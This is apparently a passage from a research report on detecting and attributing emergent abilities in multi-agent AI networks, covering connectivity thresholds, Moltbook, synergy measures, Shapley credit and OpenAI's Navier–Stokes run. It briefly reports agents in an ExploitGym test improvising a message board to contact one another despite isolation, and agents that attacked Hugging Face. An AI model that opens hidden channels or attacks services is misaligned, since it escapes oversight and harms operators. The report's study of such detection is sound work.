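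This explanation helps with forecasting, but the ability is no less sudden for anyone affected by it. A cyberattack, for example, may do little harm until it is complete, and then a lot. Evaluators should therefore measure progress through the steps of a dangerous task, as the browser ladder does, as well as whether the agents complete it. This works only if the evaluators know roughly which steps the task involves.

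### Jumps in connectivity

A network can also change abruptly in how many agents can reach one another. Suppose links form between pairs of agents at random, and each agent has $k$ links on average. If the network is very large, the share $S$ of agents in the largest connected cluster satisfies

$$S = 1 - e^{-kS}.$$

When $k$, the average number of links per agent, is 1 or less, the largest cluster is a negligible share of the network. The network is in fragments at 0.9 links per agent, but a single cluster holds 58% of all agents at 1.5.

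Growth alone can push a network past the point where a large connected cluster forms. Suppose any two agents have a one-in-a-million chance of being linked. With 900,000 agents, each has 0.9 links on average, and the largest cluster is a tiny fraction of the network. If the network grows by two thirds, to 1.5 million agents, each has 1.5 links on average, and the largest cluster contains about 875,000 agents.

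Clusters grow before this jump, so someone with a map of the links could get advance warning. Below the threshold, the average agent belongs to a cluster of about $1/(1-k)$ agents, where $k$ is the average number of links per agent. That is 2 agents at $k = 0.5$, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

Real networks form differently because popular services act as hubs, and a single hub can connect everyone at once. The agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test went from isolated to connected because one of them improvised a message board, with no gradual build-up of links beforehand.

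The connections in a network determine how far messages can spread, but they are weak evidence of what the agents can do together. Two connected agents may have no useful information to exchange, or may ignore each other's messages. Connections are still dangerous in themselves if they let a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that a large number of agents can interact very little. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed its records up to March in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. Of 1.6 million registered agents, 174,458 appeared in the record of posts and comments, and 93.5% of posts received no reply.

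On Moltbook, a few popular agents dominated. Their posts drew comments from agents that did not interact with one another, so discussions that looked like large groups worked like broadcasts. Lu and colleagues score how equally the members of a discussion take part, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for face-to-face contacts among 403 people at an event and 0.52 to 0.58 for three online human communities.

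Many of the agents may also not have been independent. Four tests for coordinated puppet accounts flagged 66% of them at least once, and about a third of the profiles that Lu and colleagues examined had verified accounts on X, which suggests human operators.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a society of agents is held back by how its agents connect, not by how capable they are. In their simulations, simple agents in groups of three adopted a norm by majority rule. When 5% of agents started with the norm, 1.6% held it at the end, and when 15% started with it, 97% did. When 10% started with it, runs ended near 1% or near 96%, with nothing in between, so two identical tests could give opposite results. This jump is real, and no choice of score would smooth it out.

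The simulations don't support the whole conclusion, though. When agents interacted in pairs, a norm that began with 5% of them reached about 91%, so interacting in groups made it harder for a small minority to spread the norm. Lu and colleagues also ran 22 language models and found that the participation score hardly varied between them, which is unsurprising because the experimenters had fixed who would talk to whom. Under identical conditions, adoption of the norm ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost complete with GPT-5.4, which suggests that adoption depends heavily on the model.

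The norm experiments measure whether agents come to agree, not whether they can do more together. Moltbook's agents also had no common task, so their failure to cooperate is weak evidence about agents that have one. The Moltbook study does show that counting registered agents vastly overstates the size of a network, so an evaluator would do better to count the agents that answer one another.

### Better coordination without more agents

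A better orchestrator or router can make a network's ability jump while its size stays the same. The three agents from the last section would solve 84% of tasks instead of 45% if a perfect router replaced a random one, and the replacement could take only an afternoon.

New models can have the same effect. The organisation that Zarov and colleagues built helped their trained model on most benchmarks, but lowered the scores of two models without that training on 12 of 16 benchmarks each. One of the two, Nemotron 3 Super, comes from the same base model as theirs. An evaluator who had tested the organisation with Nemotron would have concluded that working in groups doesn't help, and replacing Nemotron with the trained model would have made that conclusion wrong.

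Past measurements of the network would not help predict a change like this, since it comes from outside. The only protection is to test again whenever the orchestrator or the members' model changes. A developer could watch for it during training, where progress is gradual. Over 200 training steps, the average score of Zarov and colleagues' organisations on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and in some of their training environments the share of runs that included a review by another agent rose from 40% to 67%.

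### A theory of sudden roles

Agents might also organise themselves, without anyone improving anything. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a theory of when that happens. Its agents meet in pairs, and each chooses either to go or to defer, like two coding agents that want to edit the same file. If both go, each loses a point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents without roles do best to choose at random, which earns them 2.5 on average, so roles add 1.5 points per agent per meeting.

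Roles can arise because each agent carries a visible record of its past behaviour. When two agents meet, each imperfectly compares their records, and the one with the stronger record of going goes again. This strengthens its record and makes the same outcome more likely next time. The agents also accumulate winnings, and successful agents' winnings reinforce the conventions that produced them.

Whether this feedback takes hold depends on the *loop gain*, the product of four quantities: how long the records last, how much evidence an agent can weigh before acting, how clearly it can read another agent's record, and how strong the shared convention is. Suppose chance gives one agent a small lead. If the loop gain is 0.9, each round of feedback returns only 90% of the lead, so it dies away. If the gain is 1.1, the lead grows until the agent settles into a role.

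Agents may have many conventions for different situations, each with its own gain. Suppose three have gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If feedback becomes 20% stronger, only the first passes 1, and the others need much larger increases, so roles appear one set at a time. If the gains are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, the same increase pushes all three past 1 together. Puelma Touzel calls this an avalanche, and it happens without any warning in the agents' behaviour. In simulations of 2,500 agents with three conventions of different strengths, roles appeared gradually, at three separate thresholds.

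The proposed early warning relies on random differences between agents, which last longer as the gain approaches 1. Before any roles exist, the operator of a platform can measure how the agents' records vary together and use this to estimate how strong each convention is and how close together the thresholds are. In theory, the operator can then tell whether to expect an avalanche or a gradual sequence before either starts. The operator could also prevent both by making records shorter-lived or harder to read. But the estimates are rough when there are few agents, and they go out of date if the conventions drift. In an open ecosystem, there may be no one who holds all the records.

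The theory is supported by mathematics and simulations of simple numerical agents, but nobody appears to have tested it on language models. Puelma Touzel describes populations of AI agents as a promising place to build and measure such feedback loops. An experimenter could put a few hundred language-model agents into the game, lengthen their memory a little at a time, and check whether roles appear where the formula predicts.

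Even a successful test of the theory wouldn't show that dividing up roles makes a network more capable. Puelma Touzel offers the theory as a mechanism for a sudden patchwork AGI, but its agents perform no tasks and can gain at most 1.5 points per meeting. Agents that divide up roles might well complete jobs that need several specialists, but an evaluator can't use the theory to identify those jobs.

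## Can information theory tell a working collective from a crowd?

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing a group's score with the scores of its members. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, can instead be used to look for signs of teamwork in records of what agents do. Agents that fill in for one another should leave different statistical traces from agents that merely work at the same time. Researchers have found such traces in groups of language models, but the traces are poor predictors of how well a group performs.

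### What two agents know together

The basic quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An agent that has seen the coin land carries one bit about the result, and an agent that is only guessing carries none. An agent whose reports are right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits. In symbols,

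$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains of it for someone who knows $X$.

Mutual information does not show how two agents' knowledge fits together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message sent in two letters. If one letter is in code and the other explains the code, neither conveys anything alone. If both letters contain the same plain text, either one is enough. The pair carries the whole message in both cases, so its mutual information with the message is the same.

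In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed *partial information decomposition* to separate these cases. It divides what agents $A$ and $B$ jointly know about a target $Y$ into information unique to $A$, information unique to $B$, redundant information that each of them has, and synergistic information that only the two together have:

$$\begin{aligned}
I(A,B;Y) &= \text{Unique}_A + \text{Unique}_B + \text{Redundant} + \text{Synergistic}\\
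I(A;Y) &= \text{Unique}_A + \text{Redundant}\\
I(B;Y) &= \text{Unique}_B + \text{Redundant}
\end{aligned}$$

The simplest case of pure synergy is the exclusive-or. Two agents, $A$ and $B$, each hold one random bit, and the target is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing that $A$ holds a 0 gives no information about the target, because $B$ is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, but knowing both bits determines the target.

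| What the agents hold | $A$ alone | $B$ alone | Together | Together minus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random bit each, with their exclusive-or as the target | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | +1 |
| $A$ knows the target, $B$ knows nothing useful | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Both know the target | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |

Subtracting the second and third equations from the first shows that the last column always equals synergy minus redundancy. This difference is easy to calculate, but it doesn't determine either quantity separately. The decomposition has four unknowns and only three equations, so calculating synergy itself requires adding a definition of redundancy.

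### A practical test for emergence

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, used this idea to define when a system has properties that its parts lack. They choose a feature $V$ of the whole system, such as the centre of a flock of birds, and ask whether it predicts its own future better than the individual parts do. Their practical criterion is

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{i,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

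where $X_{i,t}$ is the state of part $i$ at time $t$. A positive score is enough to establish emergence in their sense. It does so under any definition of redundancy that meets a few basic conditions, and the calculation needs only statistics on two variables at a time, an advantage that Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) stress in *Greater than the parts*.

A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that has it. Suppose each agent in a group holds a private bit that changes every round, but whether the group's number of 1s is even or odd never changes. Every agent also knows a common bit that never changes. The group's state, meaning the common bit and whether the number of 1s is even, gives two bits of information about its own future. Each agent alone gives one, from the common bit. The score is therefore $2 - n$ for $n$ agents, or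 −8 for ten, even though a group of any size has one bit of synergy.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back $n-1$ times the information that all the parts share. In the example, that gives $2 - n + (n-1) = 1$, the right answer. On film of a school of ten fish, the uncorrected score was about zero and the corrected score was 0.98.

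The correction can also change which system looks most emergent. With simulated birds, the uncorrected score was highest for a loose, shifting flock and negative (−1.39) for a rigid flock that circled together. Under every correction, the rigid flock scored highest. Anyone measuring teamwork would have to decide which ranking is right, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

### Why the records need shuffling

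Real records are short, and short records produce false signals. Suppose two agents each choose "high" or "low" at random for 20 rounds. The true mutual information between their choices is zero, but an estimate from the record will average about 0.04 bits because the choices will be slightly correlated by chance. For an estimate of how well the pair's joint choice predicts its next joint choice, the false signal rises to about 0.3 bits, because the same 20 rounds are spread over 16 combinations instead of four. These errors can also push $\Psi$ down, since the formula subtracts one estimate for each agent.

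Analysts handle this with permutation tests. They shuffle the record to destroy any coordination, recalculate the score, and repeat this hundreds of times. If the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this approach to groups of AI agents. He swapped guesses among the agents within a round to test whether it matters which agent made which guess, and rearranged short blocks of rounds to test whether the order of play matters.

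### Riedl's guessing game

In Riedl's game, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many players there are.

The game is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose the target is 137 and every agent halves the remaining range each time, as the instructions recommend. All ten guess 25, and the total of 250 is too high. They move to 12 (120, too low), 18 (180, too high), 15 (150, too high), 13 (130, too low) and 14 (140, too high). Then they are stuck, because ten equal guesses can't add up to 137. They could win if seven agents said 14 and three said 13, but nobody can tell them who should say which.

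Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and the advice about halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt included a persona and told each agent to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think.

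For the practical criterion, he used the group's error (the total minus the target) as the feature $V$. He also measured synergy between pairs of agents and how well groups of three could predict the next error.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion, after correction for chance | Above zero ($p < 10^{-15}$) | Above zero ($p < 10^{-6}$) | Above zero ($p = 0.02$) |
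| What three agents jointly reveal about the next error | About zero | About zero | Clearly positive |
| What the third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly positive | About zero | About zero |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

The theory-of-mind prompt made the agents' roles more distinct and the group's behaviour more predictable. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated collective. But the gain in predictability came from alignment between pairs of agents, since a third agent added no further predictability. The three kinds of group also did not differ significantly in success rate. On the practical criterion, the evidence for emergence was strongest in the plain groups, which had the least coordination.

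The evidence for emergence is also weak in individual groups. Only about 3.5% of them passed the practical test at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. Riedl combined the results from all the groups into one test, which was highly significant, but a small minority of groups with extreme values can produce that. An evaluator judging a single network would rarely have got a positive result.

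The results for pairs depend on how Riedl processed the guesses. He sorted them into two categories in his main analysis and three in a check. With three categories and a simple correction for trends over time, groups with the theory-of-mind prompt showed no significant synergy ($p = 0.991$), while the other two kinds of group did. When he compared the groups with simulated agents that halve the range without coordinating, only the theory-of-mind groups passed ($p = 0.025$). He reasonably regards this stricter comparison as the better test of real coordination, but using it reversed which groups passed.

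### Synergy, redundancy and success

Riedl also tested whether these measures predict which groups win. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did ($\beta = 0.24$, $p = 0.014$). Each additional unit of redundancy increases synergy's odds ratio for winning by 27%. Riedl's explanation is that agents need redundancy to pursue the same goal and synergy to make different contributions to it. In the example with the target of 137, the agents have to agree on roughly where the answer lies and then split into thirteens and fourteens.

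This is a plausible account of teamwork, and research on human groups supports it, but the statistical evidence is modest. Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds, because losing groups play longer and have more time to develop patterns. About 23% of groups won before the tenth round, so he reweighted the rest to compensate. He also estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the estimate was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.053$).

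He repeated the game with four other models. The table gives the success rate, followed in brackets by the $p$-value of the practical criterion. A $p$-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of emergence.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% (0.011) | 14% (0.23) | 5.5% (0.068) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% (0.002) | 59% (0.001) | 61% (0.006) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% (0.215) | 75% (below 0.001) | 71% (below 0.001) |
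| Qwen3 235B | 51% (0.052) | 71% (0.010) | 58% (below 0.001) |

Stronger models generally won more often and showed more signs of emergence. But with the plain prompt, the test would have ranked two models in the wrong order, because the smallest Llama model passed it while winning 11% of its games and Gemini failed it while winning 60%.

Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops, unable to settle on a number after learning that 8 was too low and 9 was too high. This feedback made sense only if other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl added a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

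In Riedl's game, a single agent that could name the total itself would find any target from 0 to 500 within nine guesses by halving the range. A group would not beat that, and Riedl does not claim it would. The game is difficult only because he divided it among ten players who can't talk. That makes it useful for studying coordination, but it can't show whether coordination gives a network abilities that its members lack.

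### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose the general rule that a system's behaviour is emergent "only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes". They observe that researchers use "synergy" for several things, including interactions inside a single model, gains from adding agents, and the benefits of pairing a person with an AI. Without a common definition, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them.

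On this view, a group needs members that differ in some way, because perfectly synchronised copies can supply only redundant information. Different contexts may be enough to make copies differ, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies but took on different jobs.

Riedl and Rosas also show how to argue for synergy without calculating the full decomposition. In a study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann, people improved with AI help even on questions the AI could not answer alone. Riedl and Rosas reason that the AI's unique information about the outcome must be close to zero on those questions. If the questions are also hard for the person, redundancy is close to zero too, and any remaining gain is synergy.

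The same reasoning could apply to agent networks, since the patchwork AGI criterion also looks for tasks that no member can do alone. But the reasoning depends on recording the AI's contribution only as right or wrong. An AI that gives a wrong final answer may still supply a useful step, and that step can contain information unique to the AI.

Riedl and Rosas intend their rule to avoid the dispute over emergent abilities in single models, where apparent jumps came partly from the choice of score. They say that synergy doesn't depend on how performance is scored, but a simple case suggests that it does. Suppose two agents never interact, each does half of a job, and each succeeds half the time.

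| How the evaluator records the outcome | $A$ alone | $B$ alone | Together | Together minus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether both halves are done | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits | +0.19 |
| How many halves are done | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits | +0.5 |
| Which halves are done | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 |

The agents do the same thing in every row. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not determine the choice of target, parts, timescale or redundancy measure, and they recommend checking whether conclusions hold under other choices. That is good advice, but a regulator who needs a fixed threshold would have to choose all four in advance.

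### Problems with using synergy as a detector

A group's synergy about success can't exceed the uncertainty about whether it succeeds. If the group succeeds half the time, that uncertainty is one bit. At 95% it is 0.29 bits, at 99% it is 0.08 bits, and at 100% it is zero. So synergy approaches zero as a group becomes reliable, which is when an evaluator would most want a warning.

Parallel search shows the same problem. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each have an independent 0.5% chance of finding a security flaw, and a reliable checker recognises a real one. At least one copy succeeds 99.3% of the time. The uncertainty about the outcome is under 0.06 bits, so there can be almost no synergy, even though the group reliably does what each member nearly always fails to do. Choosing the flaw itself as the target gives no synergy either, because the agent that found it has all the information.

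Synergy can also be high in systems that have no useful ability. Rosas and colleagues calculated a score of 0.58 for drifting patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. Riedl says simple systems are known to produce such patterns and that synergy shouldn't be taken as a sign of sophisticated thinking.

#### Disagreement about redundancy

Researchers have proposed at least 19 ways to do the decomposition, and Liardi and colleagues report no consensus on which is best. Some properties that people want from a redundancy measure contradict each other, so no measure can have them all.

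Williams and Beer's original measure can give positive redundancy for agents that seem to have none. In the job with two halves, when the evaluator records which halves are done, the two agents know entirely different things, yet the measure gives one bit of redundancy. Because the total has to balance, it also gives one bit of synergy, although the agents have never interacted. A popular alternative, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual information, gives the same result. Riedl used both measures.

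This could affect his test of pairs, because the target in that test is what both agents do next. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its own last choice 90% of the time. Both measures then give 0.53 bits of synergy. Shuffling the rounds also breaks up the agents' habits, so comparing the real record with shuffled ones would remove only part of this false signal. His stricter comparison with agents that don't coordinate is a better safeguard. The plain and persona groups failed it, perhaps because some of their measured synergy was false.

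#### Too many parts and too few records

The number of terms in the full decomposition grows very quickly with the number of agents. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) gives 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. For six there are about 7.8 million. Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024), in *The Fast Möbius Transform*, say the usual calculation was practical only for up to three variables, and they offer a faster one. Riedl and Rosas still consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more.

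Analysts can calculate only part of it or examine small subsets. A network of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but about 166 million triples. Examining only pairs can miss synergy entirely. For example, if a target is the exclusive-or of three agents' bits, no pair carries any information about it.

The practical criterion avoids this explosion, but redundancy lowers its value more as a group grows. Goodall and colleagues found the same pattern in student essays when they measured how well the reasons given for a claim predict it. The reasons' joint information about the claim, minus the sum of the information from each reason alone, averaged −0.34 with two reasons, −0.87 with three and −1.41 with four.

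All of these methods also need records of every agent's state at matching times. Riedl had one number from each agent in every round. The fish study had about 10,000 time steps for each school. Agents that write code and run searches don't act in rounds, and it isn't obvious which part of their work counts as their state. In an open ecosystem, nobody would hold all the records.

Goodall and colleagues offer a way to measure how much one speaker influences another in text. They use a language model to predict what one speaker will say next, with and without access to what the other said earlier, and take the improvement in prediction as the other speaker's influence. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the average influence was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. They have not tested the method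 on networks of AI agents, and a low score doesn't mean that a speaker failed to persuade anyone.

### What the measure can establish

A positive result on the practical criterion, if it holds up against suitably shuffled data, is evidence that a group has a pattern its members do not have individually. The criterion makes the claim that a group is more than a crowd specific enough to be proved wrong. Riedl's shuffles and comparison agents can also help show whether the pattern comes from lasting roles, the timing of the agents' moves or ordinary reactions to the same feedback.

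The same tools may be better at finding hidden contact than at finding ability. Suppose an evaluator runs agents that should be isolated and notices that one agent's past actions help predict another's. Copies of a model can behave alike without contact, so the evaluator would need a comparison group known to be isolated. If the agents' actions predict one another much better than in that group, the agents are probably communicating. OpenAI could have looked for such patterns among its ExploitGym agents without knowing about the message board, although a log of their network traffic might have exposed the board with less effort.

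## Which parts of a network produced the result?

Synergy scores can suggest that agents are working together, but they don't show whose work a result depends on. Attribution is an attempt to show this by dividing a group's result among its members. It matters for detection because the right response to a dangerous network depends on where its ability comes from. If one agent could do the harm alone, a good test of that agent would have revealed this, and shutting it down may be enough. If the ability comes from a tool, such as a password that opens a hospital's records, the operator can revoke the password. If it comes from the orchestrator, it may return whenever someone connects a similar orchestrator to other agents. If it comes from the combination of parts, testing any single part won't reveal it.

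### Two ways to divide a result

Suppose a planner, a coder and a tester work on software tasks, and evaluators have measured the success rate of every coalition (subset of the agents). The numbers are invented.

| Coalition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Planner | 0 |
| Coder | 0.2 |
| Tester | 0 |
| Planner and coder | 0.5 |
| Planner and tester | 0 |
| Coder and tester | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.9 |

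The obvious method is *leave-one-out*, the removal test that can also help draw a system boundary. The success rate falls by 0.5 without the planner, by 0.9 without the coder and by 0.4 without the tester. These drops add up to 1.8, twice the group's success rate of 0.9.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each agent a share of the credit, and the shares add up to the total. If the agents join one at a time, each can be credited with the improvement when it joins. This credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

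| Order of joining | Planner adds | Coder adds | Tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, tester | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Planner, tester, coder | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, tester | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Coder, tester, planner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tester, planner, coder | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, planner | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| **Leave-one-out** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

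Before rounding, the Shapley values sum to 0.9. For a group $N$ of $n$ agents, if $v(S)$ is the success rate of coalition $S$, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ in how they treat success that needs several agents. The coder achieves 0.2 alone. Adding the planner gives another 0.3, and adding the tester instead gives another 0.2. The remaining 0.2 of the group's 0.9 appears only when all three work together. Leave-one-out counts each pair's portion twice and the three-way portion three times, so its shares add up to 1.8. The Shapley value splits each portion equally among the agents it needs, so the planner gets half of the 0.3 and a third of the three-way 0.2. For detection, the breakdown by combination is more useful than either set of shares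 because it shows that 0.7 of the 0.9 depends on agents working together.

An operator can use leave-one-out to see what would happen if one agent were removed and the others stayed. The Shapley value instead divides credit among the agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the unique fair division rule, where "fair" means, among other things, that interchangeable agents get equal shares and an agent that never adds anything gets nothing. This is a good way to divide a payment, and economists have also used it to divide the risk of a banking crisis among banks. But an agent's share of credit doesn't measure its ability, since the coder's share is 0.52 although it succeeds only 20% of the time alone.

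Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are both misleading when a network contains copies of the same agent. Suppose ten copies can each carry out an attack 90% of the time, and working together doesn't help them. Each copy's leave-one-out score is zero, as it was for the two hired agents that both knew the law, and each copy's Shapley value is 0.09. An evaluator who read these as danger scores would conclude that no copy was dangerous, even though any one of them could carry out the attack alone 90% of the time.

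### The cost in test runs

Leave-one-out needs one test of the full group and one with each agent removed, or 21 tests for 20 agents. Calculating Shapley values exactly means testing all $2^n - 1$ coalitions of $n$ agents, which is seven for three agents, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. Each test takes many runs to give a reliable success rate.

Random sampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Evaluators can pick a random order of agents and a random task, try the task once each time another agent joins, and repeat with a new order and task. An agent's contribution in any one order lies between −1 and 1, so about 1,600 orders are enough to estimate its share to within five percentage points 95% of the time, regardless of the group's size. With 20 agents, this takes 32,000 runs, which is a lot but possible if the tasks are short.

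Even with sampling, the method doesn't work for very large groups. With 10,000 agents, the average share can't exceed a hundredth of a percentage point, far below the margin of error. Evaluators would have to treat each team, or all the agents with the same role, as a single part. Four such parts have only 15 coalitions, but the result won't show which member of a team mattered.

### When agents adjust to a missing teammate

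Both methods assume that each coalition has a fixed success rate, but this is often false for language-model agents. If the tester is removed, the coder may start testing its own programs. Suppose this raises the success rate of the planner and coder from 0.5 to 0.7. The tester's leave-one-out score then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and its Shapley value falls from 0.17 to 0.10, although the full group still succeeds 90% of the time. Removing the tester can also lower the pair's success rate, and so raise the tester's scores, if the planner wastes its budget waiting for the missing tester's report.

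When evaluators remove an agent from a network, they have to decide whether the remaining agents may reorganise. If they are testing for danger, they should allow it, because an attacker who lost an agent would reorganise the rest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reorganised without being told to.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that performance depends on which agents are present and also on the workflow, who can communicate with whom and how agents handle intermediate work. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, three agents did better than a single agent at web research when they debated, and worse when they worked separately. The three agents' success rate is therefore defined only for a particular way of working together.

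Another approach is to keep every agent and change only what one of them does. COMA, a 2018 training method for groups of agents, compares the result of an agent's action with what the group could have expected if that agent had acted differently and the others had acted the same. This avoids leaving teammates waiting for a missing agent, but it doesn't show how the others would have adjusted to the different action.

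### Dividing credit among language-model agents

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the Shapley value to set payments among language-model agents that each pursue their own reward. With two agents, there are only two orders to average. Using the rates in the table above, a planner and coder who succeed half the time would get 0.15 and 0.35. In longer tasks, an agent often can't tell what its work will be worth, so the *Shapley-Coop* workflow has the agents communicate, estimate their contributions and bargain. That may be a sensible way to agree on payments, but it is weak evidence about who produced the result, since agents that bargain well could get more credit than they earned.

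Developers can also build a capable group without solving attribution. Zarov and colleagues use a shared reward, and they mention that the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the orchestrator, partly because it was unclear how to divide credit among the agents. An outside evaluator therefore can't assume that the developer knows which agents matter.

A simpler experiment can separate the effect of communication from that of running more agents. Across 12 benchmarks, Zarov and colleagues compared their organisation of agents with eight independent attempts followed by a step that selected one answer. Average scores were similar, but the researchers estimated that the organisation took a little over half the time. On those tasks, at least, working together seems to have saved time rather than improved the answers.

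### Which agent caused the failure?

When a network fails, investigators can try to find the cause in its logs without rerunning anything. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. Its Who&When dataset contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error.

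The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the responsible step was right only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, leading reasoning models at the time, weren't accurate enough to be useful. An operator who shut down the agent that the best method identified would have chosen the wrong one almost half the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the investigators of the Hugging Face incident still warned that GPT-5.6 Sol may have misjudged the logs it read for them.

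Some failures have no single cause. If the coder writes a bug and the tester misses it, correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, so both are decisive. If the coder and the planner each make a separate fatal mistake, the run still fails when only one is corrected, so a leave-one-out test attributes the failure to neither.

Successful attacks cause a similar problem. When an attack has five necessary steps, removing any one of them stops it, so every step gets full credit. This does little to show who was most responsible, but it means defenders need to block only one step.

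### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven million-dollar prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long wondered whether a smooth flow can break down. In the agents' proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The public evidence doesn't show that the network did something no single agent could have done alone.

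People steered the run throughout, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Staff started it on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem, such as proving that fluids stay smooth or showing that they break down. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. In response, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. Partway through, they also switched to a version of the model with more training.

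Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance. That group finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step.

OpenAI's account mentions no single-agent run for comparison. But Noam Brown of OpenAI gave most of the credit to a very powerful model, according to Understanding AI. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said.

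He was probably speaking loosely, but his claim has testable consequences. If we treat the new model and the swarm as two parts, and assume that an older model would have failed with or without a swarm, the swarm's Shapley value is half the difference between the new model's success rate with a swarm and its success rate alone. If the swarm always succeeds, a share under 10% means that a single agent would succeed more than 80% of the time. OpenAI has published nothing that supports a rate that high, and the rate would depend on how long the single agent was given to work.

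Giving one agent the group's whole token budget isn't practical. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent if all 10,000 ran throughout. At the same pace, one agent would need about 100 years to use that many tokens. It might need fewer, since it wouldn't duplicate other agents' work. Ord's estimates of how much agents hinder one another, extrapolated to 10,000 agents, imply that one agent could match the group in one to six years.

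Smaller changes to the run would be more informative.

| Change to the run | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 agents that can't exchange messages | The value of communication |
| 1,000 agents instead of 10,000 | The value of size |
| No guidance from staff after the start | The contribution of people |
| GPT-6 Astra instead of the internal model | The contribution of the model |

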